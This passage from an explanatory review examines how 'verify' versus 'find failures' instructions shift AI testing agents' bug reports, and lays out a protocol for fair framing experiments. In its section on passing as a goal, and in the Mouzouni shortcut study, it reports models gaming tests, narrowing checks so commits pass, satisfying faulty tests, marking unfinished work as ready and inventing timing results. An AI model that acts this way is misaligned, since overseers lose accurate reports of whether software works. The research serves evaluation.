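Five of the nine kinds of behaviour in the last row appeared under no other condition. Choosing between the checks requires looking at both validity and coverage, because the structured checks did best on validity but covered almost nothing, and the exploratory checks did best on coverage but 70% of them were invalid.

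The preprint describes this as a preliminary pilot on two families of bugs. A second round of labelling agreed with the first on only 81% of a sample of checks, and the preprint states that the annotators' independence could not be confirmed. The pilot is useful for illustrating the trade-off, but it doesn't give a good estimate of its size.

### Real faults that a search uncovered

The case for suspicious agents is that software can pass its tests and still contain many faults. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search for bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025. The projects averaged about 3,100 tests each, and the researchers made sure the tests passed. A single run with one model could still produce thousands of findings.

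To check the reported bugs, the researchers gave samples of findings from nine models to a panel of other models, which had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. The panel judged about 85% of the findings valid. People graded 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with it on 93% of those where both reached a conclusion. The share of valid findings was 64–73% for three of the nine models and 89–95% for the others.

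The maintainers mostly fixed bugs other than those the agents reported. Over the next 18 months they repaired 2,457 bugs that were present at the start. In the main comparison of ten models, at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of these. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Agents reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, whereas maintainers more often added missing support for some kind of input. Many of the agents' findings may be real but trivial. Others may matter but remain unfixed because maintainers don't know about them or lack the time.

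A more thorough search produced more reports that matched real fixes, but also many more that didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65 bugs across all 20 projects when it audited each in one session with a basic prompt, and 32% of them matched bugs that maintainers later fixed. When the researchers divided the projects into 740 smaller searches and supplied more context, it reported 2,774 bugs, of which 7% matched. The second approach added about 2,700 reports and about 170 matches.

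Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in curl. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and kept one. Three of the others were false positives about shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the team classified the fourth rejected finding as an ordinary bug and rated the remaining vulnerability "low" severity.

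The scan nevertheless found a real vulnerability in code for which the project had already published 188 vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that finding it required a find-failures instruction, because no matching run used a verify instruction. The experiment by Paina and colleagues doesn't show this either, since it compares agents with test suites and maintainers. heise also reports that Stenberg now sees many high-quality security reports from researchers who use AI. A secondary account, besthub.dev's *cURL Founder Tests Anthropic Mythos on 176K Lines of C Code*, says that other AI tools had helped the project fix 200–300 bugs and about a dozen vulnerabilities over the previous eight to ten months.

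### When the reports are worth sorting

One confirmed vulnerability in five reports is a precision of 20%. By the threshold for flagging an item, such a report is worth checking if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Curl easily meets this condition because a false alarm takes its team an hour or two, while a missed vulnerability could affect billions of devices. Stenberg says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that one report of a significant flaw led curl to move its October 2026 release forward by a few weeks.

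For ordinary bugs, whether the reports are worth reading depends on what counts as a false alarm. If a finding is useful only when it matches a bug that maintainers soon fix, about 7% of the findings in Paina and colleagues' experiment were useful, and reading the reports makes sense only if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. If every valid bug is useful, 85% of the findings were useful, and reading the reports makes sense even when a miss is less bad than a false alarm.

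Reading the findings takes far more effort than producing them. The most expensive run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $1,185 and returned 8,285 findings, or about 14 cents each. At ten minutes per finding, a developer would need 69 hours to read the roughly 414 findings for one project. Findings based on invented requirements could take longer, because the developer may have to ask someone else what the software is meant to do.

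A false alarm does more harm when an agent acts on it without review. A developer can close a mistaken report, but an unnecessary patch adds code to maintain and may break code that worked. A missed fault can also be serious, even on a small site. A payment button that a screen reader can't identify would prevent some blind customers from buying anything, and a developer who has given up on a long list of trivial findings won't see the button listed there.

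## Which explanations fit the evidence?

At least five explanations could account for an agent that reports 12 passing tests when told to verify software and a list of faults when told to search for failures. The instruction may change how much evidence the agent needs before it reports a fault, where it looks, or what it assumes about the software. Training that rewards passing checks may have taught the agent to treat passing as the goal. Human writing about testing may also have taught it to associate each instruction with a different kind of work. Several explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

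| Explanation | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting threshold moves | On the same evidence, the agent states the same probability of a fault under both instructions, but flags more items when told to find failures | The gap remains after applying one fixed cut-off to the stated probabilities |
| The search changes | The agent opens different pages, tries different inputs or stops at a different point, and the reports converge when both instructions come with the same record | The reports differ just as much on a shared record |
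| The agent accepts a presupposition | "Find the bug" raises the stated probability of a fault on the same evidence, unless a note says there may be no bug | The stated probability stays the same, or the note makes no difference |
| Training makes passing the working goal | Models with more of this training more often weaken or discard a correct test that fails | Versions of one model with and without this training treat failing tests alike |
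| The agent imitates two testing traditions | Testers' trade terms change the checks and the report more than plain words with the same meaning | Plain paraphrases have the same effect |

### Less evidence needed, or more faults expected?

A lower reporting threshold fits the code verdicts collected by Shahriar and colleagues, where extra detections came with almost as many extra false alarms. The models had no choice about what to examine, so a change in how they searched can't have produced the effect.

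But "find the bug" could produce the same verdicts by leading the agent to assume that there is one. Let b be the base rate, the share of items that are faulty. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the item is faulty than if it is sound. Combining the cost threshold from earlier with Bayes' rule, the agent should flag an item when

L > (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − b) / b

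where C_fa is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. If both errors are equally bad and 10% of items are faulty, L has to exceed 1 × 0.9/0.1, or 9. Now suppose the agent takes "find the bug" to mean that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-off drops to 1/9 × 9, or 1. If it instead takes the words to mean that half of the items are faulty, and still treats the errors as equally bad, the cut-off also drops to 1.

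The agent would flag the same items in both cases, but it should state different probabilities. For an item with L = 3, it should put the probability of a fault at 0.25 if only the costs have changed, and at 0.75 if it now expects more faults. So a list of verdicts, however long, can't show whether the agent moved its threshold or accepted the presupposition.

Stated probabilities might help distinguish between these explanations, but they may not reliably reflect what a model has worked out. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes earlier work that compared a model's internal states on correct and incorrect programs for the same task. Rankings based on the internal states placed the correct program higher, but rankings based on the model's output probability or stated confidence did not. If an internal signal like this stayed the same under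 both instructions while the verdicts changed, it would suggest that the wording affects the model's decision to report a fault, not how it reads the code.

Other experiments provide evidence that models accept presuppositions. Naming a wrong answer in the question lowered most models' accuracy in *Framing QA*, and agents sent to fix a bug that no longer existed often changed the code anyway. But presupposition probably isn't the whole explanation. Shahriar and colleagues' find-failures instruction asked only for "potential" violations, which hardly implies that there are any, and recall was still about 20 points higher than under the verify instruction. The longest prompt in Jin and Chen's experiment didn't imply a fault either, yet it increased wrongful rejections.

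Models also reject some false claims. In Liu and Gao's experiment, they rejected many false notes about missing safety checks, which they could test against the code. The claim "There is a bug somewhere on this site" is much harder to disprove, because an agent that finds nothing may just have looked in the wrong places. A vague presupposition may therefore be more persuasive than a specific one, but neither experiment tested this.

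### Where the agent looks and when it stops

If the instruction affects which inputs an agent tries, the two reports can differ even if the agent would interpret any given page the same way. The best evidence that instructions can affect what an agent tries is the experiment by Cao, Deng and Kersting, in which a statement of purpose changed what Codex checked. Other studies of search and effort provide weaker or less direct evidence.

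*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) counted the steps an agent took while investigating bugs, such as reading a file or tracing a path through the code. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, worked on nine scenarios from a single AI pipeline of about 3,000 lines. Six described a bug to fix, and three asked for a review of a module. In the larger of two experiments, the agent went through all nine scenarios five times under each of three conditions: no added prompt, a prompt that expressed trust in the agent, and a prompt that threatened to replace it.

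| Average over five runs of nine scenarios | No added prompt | Trusting prompt | Threatening prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Problems the task had not mentioned | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The differences between the trusting prompt and no prompt were statistically significant, but those between the threatening prompt and no prompt were not. This suggests that a prompt can make an agent search for longer. It doesn't show that trust was the reason, because the trusting prompt also contained a five-step debugging method, which could have added steps by itself.

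WUJI, an independent researcher, wrote the trusting prompt, designed the scenarios and decided which problems counted as unmentioned. The paper leaves an independent check of the problems' quality to future work, so some of the additional problems may be false positives. The smaller experiment's totals are also inconsistent. Under the trusting prompt, it lists 51 unmentioned problems but only 33 overall, although WUJI defines the overall figure to include unmentioned problems.

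An instruction to "verify" can itself make an agent look for failures. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested agents on simulated healthcare administration, in which an agent moves a patient's case through several apps and a grader then checks the state of the system. Agents often made changes without confirming that the app had saved them, so Johnson and Naimi added one sentence telling the agent to re-read every change it made.

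With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B, the sentence raised the average reward on 20 tasks from 0.431 to 0.590, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the number of tasks completed in full from 2 to 4. The abstract's claim that it "doubles task success" is strong for a gain of two tasks. A paired test gave a p-value of about 0.75, so chance could easily have produced the difference. A procedure of about 5,200 characters did worse than no procedure, with an average reward of 0.393, so longer instructions about careful work don't necessarily lead to better work.

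Even if the gain is real, the agent was checking whether its own last action had failed. This is a narrow search for failures, and the agent could compare the result with what it had tried to save. An agent told to verify someone else's ticket site has no such record, and the instruction doesn't reward it for finding that everything works.

Instructions can also change what an agent does with something it finds. Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, ran about 10,000 trials of small programming tasks in isolated environments, each with a planted shortcut that let the tests pass without a correct program. The prompt always included an instruction to respect the rules, and one other sentence varied. A few versions of that sentence that redescribed the job led Claude Sonnet 4 to try to use the shortcut in up to 40% of trials, compared with 0–2% under an ordinary description.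 Promises of a bonus, threats and deadlines had no detectable effect.

An instruction to list all the files on the system had no detectable effect either, even though it should have shown the agent the shortcut. Mouzouni concludes that finding the shortcut wasn't the obstacle, and that the agent acts on what it finds if the action seems part of its task. By analogy, an agent asked to create tests might see "Booking confirmed" after entering impossible dates and carry on, because judging the site's rules doesn't seem part of its task.

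The data don't fully support the analogy. The main trials kept no full transcripts, and the detector searched tool calls for certain words, so it couldn't distinguish an agent that looked at the shortcut from one that used it. Mouzouni also says the design can't separate four explanations for the effect. The redescription may have changed the agent's goal, made exploration more likely from the start, made the rule less prominent, or directly affected which words the model was likely to produce next.

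Some evidence suggests that a prompt has little influence on the total amount of checking. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 bug-fixing tasks. It compared the same models in two frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions), one with 350 characters of instructions and the other with 5,602. The agents used more scripts to reproduce the bug in one framework and more searches in the other, but they did almost the same amount of validation, at 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run.

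This counts against the idea that any change of wording will make an agent stop much earlier or later. But Mehtiyev and Assunção didn't compare "verify" with "find failures", so switching between those two could still have that effect. An agent can also reach very different conclusions with the same number of actions, depending on what it tries. For example, 20 successful bookings could lead it to a different conclusion than 20 attempts at impossible ones.

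### Passing as the working goal

Developers train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes tests. If passing has become a goal in itself, an agent writing tests for the checkout page will have a reason to change £90 to £81 even when nobody has told it to deliver a passing suite.

Some of the closest evidence comes from a 2026 study of task gaming, in which a model appears to complete a task without actually doing so. The researchers asked DeepSeek v4 Pro to write a script that would check every Python file in a folder for type errors (values of the wrong kind) and block a commit if it found any. The model also had to commit a change that passed this check, but the folder already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs, the model didn't fix them. It typically wrote a check that covered only the files in the new commit, so the commit passed.

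The model did this less often when the instructions said that a person or program would review the script. The reduction was larger when the reviewer was a senior engineer than when it was a simple pattern-matching program. A fixed habit of making checks pass wouldn't depend on the reviewer, so the behaviour seems to depend on what the model expects the reviewer to notice.

In another task, the model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required 7 not to be prime. The model more often wrote code to satisfy the faulty test when the reward was all or nothing than when it received credit for each test passed. The request was the same in both cases, so trying to follow it doesn't explain the difference. The model sometimes wrote "I want to pass" in its reasoning. This is weak evidence of a goal, because removing such sentences and letting the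 model continue reduced how often it satisfied the faulty test by only about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Whether the model expects to be checked doesn't explain every case, however. In a task about speeding up a web dashboard, the model sometimes gamed the task by marking its work as ready without having met the target. In one such run, it had noticed that the project's full test was switched off. When the researchers restarted that run from just before the decision and announced that the test was back on, the gaming disappeared. In a different run, the timing tool was unreliable, and the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that its code was probably fast enough. The same announcement didn't help in that run. The model marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 restarts without the announcement and in 55 of 57 with it.

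These experiments changed the model's circumstances but not its training, so they can't show that training caused the behaviour. The request in the type-checking task also explicitly required passing. A fair test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how much reward they received for passing checks. The explanation also covers only part of what the forum tester saw, since a long list of doubtful accessibility problems doesn't make any test pass. Codex's response to one added paragraph suggests that an instruction can override the goal of passing checks, at least in some models.

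### Two traditions of testing

The forum tester wondered whether AI systems have picked up two human traditions, testing to verify and testing to learn. Language models have presumably learned from plenty of text about both. "Create tests" may then lead a model to imitate the first tradition and produce a passing test suite, while "find bugs" may lead it to imitate the second and produce a list of concerns.

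Shahriar and colleagues make a similar conjecture about security: telling a model to verify standards may lead it to do routine compliance checking, while telling it to identify threats may lead it to act as a red team, a group that looks for ways to attack a system. They included task wording in the experiment because of this conjecture, but they didn't test imitation separately from the other explanations, and a lower threshold would produce the same verdicts.

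If agents imitate how people in a particular job work, giving them that job should change how they behave. Mouzouni's results are mixed. Of the four models that reacted, three used the shortcut less when given security roles than when the task was redescribed, but the fourth used it slightly more.

Imitation should also affect how an agent writes about undisputed facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this outside software with 160 scenarios. In each one, a model summarised six facts for somebody making a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Three facts favoured the decision and three counted against it. The model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another as an employee of an organisation with an interest in the outcome, using the same facts in the same order.

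The goal rarely changed which facts appeared. The measure compares the share of favourable facts in the summary with the share of adverse ones, so leaving out one adverse fact changes it by 0.33. The average shift was at most 0.03 in any of the 12 model configurations, and zero for GPT-5.4. The goal changed the wording much more. Each mention of a fact scored 1 if its language favoured the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30. For example, a model could describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Favourable facts also tended to appear earlier.

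For the checkout page, this suggests that an agent that has recognised the double discount will usually mention it under either instruction. But under a verify instruction, it might put the fault after a list of passing tests and call it a small pricing discrepancy. A reader, or another model that assigns the score, could then judge the same fault differently.

But summarising six short facts is an easy case. An agent that has tested a website must condense a long record, and many of its findings are doubtful, whereas the facts in *JANUS* were true by definition. Those experiments are therefore little help in understanding the reporting threshold, which only matters when there is doubt. Agents also seem less reliable when the facts concern their own work. In the dashboard task, DeepSeek v4 Pro invented timing results in 38 of 100 restarts of one run, and its written reasoning showed no plan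 to mislead anyone. The style of the summaries doesn't prove imitation either, since a model that was only serving the organisation's interest would write in much the same way.

### Do prompts matter less for stronger models?

Mehtiyev and Assunção argue that the choice of framework matters less with newer models. It changed the share of bugs fixed by 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 0.9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. Two agents using the same model also agreed on the outcome of 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85–93% with the two newer models.

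The trend is less clear than the three figures suggest. The first two compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, but the third compares OpenHands with Sonar. These frameworks also differ in their tools, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the prompt. Each agent attempted each task only once. A prompt that makes little difference to whether a model fixes a known bug could still affect whether the model calls a doubtful page faulty.

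The code verdicts partly support the same view. On average, the recall gap between the verify and find-failures instructions was about 11 points for Shahriar and colleagues' three commercial models and 25 points for the five open ones. Two of the commercial models already caught at least 90% of the vulnerable functions under the neutral prompt, so they had less room to improve. The two groups differed less in false positives, with average gaps of about 15 and 20 points, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, was 23 points.

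Mouzouni also found less gaming in newer models. Across four OpenAI models released over 11 months, the average gaming rate under five of the most effective sentences fell from 9.2% to 0%. Mouzouni warns that the models differ in ability as well as safety training, and that the newest and smallest may have been unable to use the shortcut.

Other results show that instructions can strongly affect recent models. Johnson and Naimi's full procedure didn't help weaker models on average, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on requests for insurers to approve treatment from 24% to 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 12% to 32%. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7 of 25 tasks with or without the procedure. On another type of insurance case, the procedure lowered Gemini's average reward by 0.248. These figures are rough because there were only 25 tasks of each type, but they don't suggest that strong models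 ignore their instructions.

The effect may depend on whether the prompt gives the model information it lacks. Telling a strong model to reproduce a bug before fixing it changes little, because it would do that anyway. But without being told, it can't infer that nobody will be watching its program after it finishes, or that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

### Suspicion and purpose

Several of these mechanisms could act in a single run. An agent creating tests for the checkout page might begin with ordinary purchases because most published test suites do, and then replace £90 with £81 to get a passing result. If told to find bugs, the same agent might assume one exists, try unusual combinations of discount codes, and report a rounding difference it would otherwise have ignored. The two scores would then reflect different searches, expectations and thresholds for reporting. Separating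 these effects requires an experiment that pairs each instruction with the records gathered under both instructions.

The clearest contrast in the existing evidence is that suspicious wording mostly moved the reporting threshold in code verdicts, while stating a purpose improved what Codex's checks caught.

It is still unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the purpose and how much from being free to act on it, because only Codex could choose what to examine. Nobody gave Codex an instruction that was merely suspicious, or gave the code reviewers tools and a stated purpose, so the evidence is too limited to conclude that stating a purpose works and suspicion doesn't.

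## How can a framing effect be tested fairly?

A fair test of framing changes only the instruction and measures false alarms as well as detections. In the protocol below, an item is one thing to review, such as a function or a website feature. An arm is the group of runs that receive one kind of instruction.

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect items with known faults and a sound version of each | Taking a greater readiness to flag for better detection |
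| 2. Add a neutral arm | Not knowing which of the two instructions moved the verdicts |
| 3. Write about six paraphrases of each instruction | Taking the effect of one odd sentence for the effect of the framing |
| 4. Give every arm the same tools, budget, stopping rule and output form | Crediting the wording with the effect of extra time or a different form |
| 5. Start each run in a fresh context, and repeat it | Carry-over from earlier verdicts, and chance |
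| 6. Have people who don't know the arm judge the findings | Judges who see what they expect to see |
| 7. Write down the analysis before the first run | Trying analyses until one shows an effect |

### Items and instructions

The simplest way to get matched items is to break a working feature and keep both versions. A tester could take 100 features of the ticket site, such as the date check on the booking form, and plant one fault in each. The tester could also use versions of real software from before and after a bug fix. Real bugs are more representative than planted ones, but the fixed version may contain another, unrecorded fault. In either case, the tester should confirm that the agent's tools can expose each fault.

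The three instructions should name the same standard and differ only in their aim:

| Arm | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Verify | Check this feature against its written requirements to confirm that it meets them. |
| Find failures | Check this feature against its written requirements to find where it fails to meet them. |
| Neutral | Check this feature against its written requirements to determine whether it meets them. |

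Each of these then needs paraphrases. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires that paraphrases keep the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. In Messing's own test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, four paraphrases gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, but a fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Messing excluded it because scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. An experimenter who used such a prompt as the only find-failures wording might report a large framing effect that was actually caused by the missing instruction.

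Six paraphrases is a compromise between cost and precision. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that three phrasings give an imprecise estimate of how much phrasing matters, and notes that repeating one fixed prompt doesn't measure it.

### Equal conditions

An agent told to find failures may simply work longer. To learn whether it also works differently, the experimenter can give every arm the same limit, such as 30 tool calls per feature, and the same rule for stopping early. Measuring how the instruction affects when an agent chooses to stop requires a separate experiment without the shared stopping rule.

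At the end of every run, the agent should report whether the item meets its requirements, how probable a fault is, and what the evidence is. If the requested output differs between runs, that difference can itself change the verdict, as it did when Jin and Chen's prompt asked for a fix.

The model's reasoning setting also has to be the same for each framing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers looked normal with reasoning on, even when 75% of the advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Changing an instruction is much milder than retraining a model, but a framing effect could also be visible at one setting and hidden at the other, so it's worth testing both.

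The experimenter should run trials from all arms in a mixed, random order instead of finishing one arm before starting the next. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that such an update during a study can look like an effect of the treatment.

### Why each run needs a fresh context

If an agent verifies the ticket site, gives it 10 out of 10 and then searches for failures in the same conversation, the first score may influence the second. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of influence in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second added that the text was a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The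 researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text, but they didn't tell the models this.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. The effect was weakest for code review, where scores fell by 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers. This is mildly reassuring for software testing, although only five of the texts were code reviews.

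The effect appeared in categories as well as scores. GPT-4.1's accuracy in classifying 219 messages from a company's compliance system fell from 76% to 68% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the whole block of added information, because the third condition introduced an attempt number along with the score. Their way of calculating confidence intervals is also worth copying. They made 192,000 calls to the models but based the intervals on the 20 texts, because 100 scores of one text provide very little information about other texts.

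Anchoring would probably have pulled the forum tester's two scores, a 10 and a 0, closer together, so it's an unlikely explanation for the gap. But the study used only low earlier scores, and an earlier 10 might have a different effect.

The experimenter should restore the files, browser and database to the same state before every run. Starting a new conversation is not enough, because an agent's notes can remain in files and a test booking can remain in the site's database.

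### How much do verdicts vary without any change of framing?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question disagreed with its majority verdict. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median disagreement rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but 28% of the questions had a rate above 20%.

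These figures probably overstate how often a reviewer would change its verdict about a clear fault. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and varied their order between trials, so some of the changes may be due to order rather than chance. Both models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are also small and old by current standards.

The figures still show what a framing experiment is up against. Suppose each verdict on an item has a 13.6% chance of differing from the majority. Two runs with exactly the same instruction then disagree with probability

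2 × 0.136 × 0.864 ≈ 0.23

Even with an unchanged prompt, the experimenter would see about 23 changed verdicts in 100 items, or somewhat fewer if a few items cause most of the instability. A list of changed verdicts is therefore not evidence of a framing effect. An effect of the instruction should produce more changes in one direction than the other, because chance changes go in both directions about equally often.

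Yagubyan also used 10 of the questions to compare two prompts meant to be equivalent. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second prompt added step-by-step instructions, so by Messing's standard it wasn't a pure paraphrase, and some narrow majorities may have changed by chance. But a researcher who had labeled the prompts "verify" and "find failures" could have mistaken these changes for a framing effect. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) makes the related point that with only one answer per prompt, the prompt's effect can't be separated from chance variation.

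The number of times to repeat each item depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time on average, which helps someone who needs a reliable verdict on every item. A framing experiment needs a reliable average over many items, where much of the noise in single verdicts cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty. In that example, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After three or four repeats, money is usually better spent on more items. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour and bias the result.

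Repeated runs matter more when each run covers a whole site, because giving up early or failing to log in affects the agent's verdicts on every feature. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value from one run per arm describes only those two runs. Whole-site tests therefore need many runs per arm, however many features the site has.

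Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares a model with itself. For a framing experiment, this means running the "verify" arm twice and analysing the results as if they came from different instructions. A clear difference between the two sets would show that something other than the wording varies between runs.

### Judging the findings

When the faults are known in advance, some of the grading is mechanical, but a person still has to decide whether a finding describes the right fault. The protocol should separately count correct flags that give the wrong reason.

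The judges shouldn't know which instruction produced a finding. Even with the prompt removed, a report's wording may reveal the instruction, for example if it begins "I searched for bugs and found the following" or has a suspicious tone. To hide these clues, researchers can copy each finding into a standard form that gives the feature, input, result and reason for calling it a fault, then mix the findings from all the arms. Two people can judge each finding independently. Asking them to guess the arm shows whether the blinding worked.

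LLM judges can handle more findings, but they need the same precautions. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out as long as they affect both sides of a comparison equally. In a framing experiment the effects may be unequal, because a judge biased towards an alarming tone would favour one arm. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using several judge models and checking a sample of their decisions against people's is safer than relying on one judge.

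### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can collect data from language models so easily that they can try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that this raises the risk of false positives. Messing cites a re-evaluation of studies that used models to label text, where researchers could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by deliberately choosing the model and prompt.

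The written plan should specify the paraphrases, the number of runs, the main outcome, the statistical test and the smallest difference that would matter. It should also say how to treat crashed runs and unreadable answers, because that choice can change the result substantially and should be made before the experimenter knows which answer it favours. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, an LLM judge's error rate was 4.7% among readable verdicts, and as high as 18.3% if every unreadable verdict counted as an error.

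A pilot study is useful for finding unclear prompts and estimating costs, but the main experiment shouldn't reuse its items. Kaplan chose two of seven traits for further study because they had changed most clearly in a preliminary run, then wrote new questions so that lucky results from that run couldn't carry over.

### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose an agent reviews 100 faulty features and the sound version of each, once under the verify instruction and once under the find-failures instruction. These results are invented:

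| Flagged as faulty | Faulty items | Sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Under both instructions | 50 | 45 |
| Only under "find failures" | 28 | 26 |
| Only under "verify" | 8 | 7 |
| Under neither | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Recall is 58% under the verify instruction (50 + 8) and 78% under the find-failures instruction (50 + 28). The false positive rate is 52% (45 + 7) and 71% (45 + 26). The paired differences are

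(28 − 8) / 100 = +20 percentage points for faulty items

(26 − 7) / 100 = +19 percentage points for sound items

McNemar's exact test, which Shahriar and colleagues used for their code verdicts, shows whether chance could easily have produced such differences. It ignores the items that received the same verdict twice, because they favour neither instruction. If the wording had no effect, each of the remaining items would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. For the faulty items, the question is how often 36 tosses would split as unevenly as 28 to 8:

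p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,8)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.0012

C(36,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 36, and the factor of 2 covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. For the sound items, the same calculation with 33 tosses and a split of 26 to 7 gives p ≈ 0.0013. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either split.

The find-failures instruction raised detection of faulty items from 58% to 78% (p = 0.0012), but the agent also flagged 19 more of the sound items. Precision barely changed (about 53% and 52%), and d' rose only from 0.15 to 0.22, so the increase in detection came almost entirely from a greater readiness to flag. A study with only faulty items would have shown only the increase in detection, which would have looked like an improvement in finding faults.

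Neither of the two p-values tests whether detection improved. That depends on the difference between the two differences, which is 20 − 19 = 1 point. With b and c as the numbers of items that changed in each direction and n as the number of items, the standard error of each paired difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

This gives standard errors of 5.7 points for the faulty items and 5.4 for the sound ones. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the 1-point difference is √(5.7² + 5.4²), or about 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +16. The experiment is consistent with no improvement, but also with a fairly large one. Kaplan's method gives the size of the largest change that could have gone undetected, here about 16 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take roughly 950 pairs. If the two versions of a feature tend to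 change verdict together, analysing each pair as a unit would give a narrower interval for the same number of items.

### Items and paraphrases as sources of variation

The worked example used a single sentence for each framing, so its results apply only to those two sentences. According to *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit this fallacy when they draw a conclusion about language in general from a result that may depend on the particular words they used.

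Suppose the recall that different paraphrases of one framing produce has a standard deviation of 6 points. The gap between two framings, with V paraphrases each, then has a standard error from wording alone of

√(2 × 6² / V)

With one paraphrase per framing, the standard error from wording is 8.5 points, and adding items doesn't reduce it. Combined with the 5.7 points from the faulty items, it makes the gap 20 ± 20 points, barely distinguishable from zero. Using six paraphrases per framing reduces the wording error to 3.5 points, and the gap becomes 20 ± 13.

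Messing showed the danger with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt should have contained the correct value 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around a slightly wrong value.

One way to include both sources of variation is a mixed-effects model, which treats the items and paraphrases as samples from larger sets. For the verify and find-failures arms, it could be

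z(probability of a flag) = β₀ + β₁ × find + β₂ × faulty + β₃ × find × faulty + item effect + paraphrase effect

Here "find" is 1 under the find-failures instruction and 0 under the verify instruction, and "faulty" is 1 for faulty items and 0 for sound ones. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more readily the agent flags sound items under the find-failures instruction. The coefficient β₃ measures any extra increase for faulty items, which corresponds to a change in d'. A large β₁ with a β₃ near zero means the instruction moved the agent's threshold for flagging items. The instruction may affect some items more than others, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests letting its effect vary between items as well.

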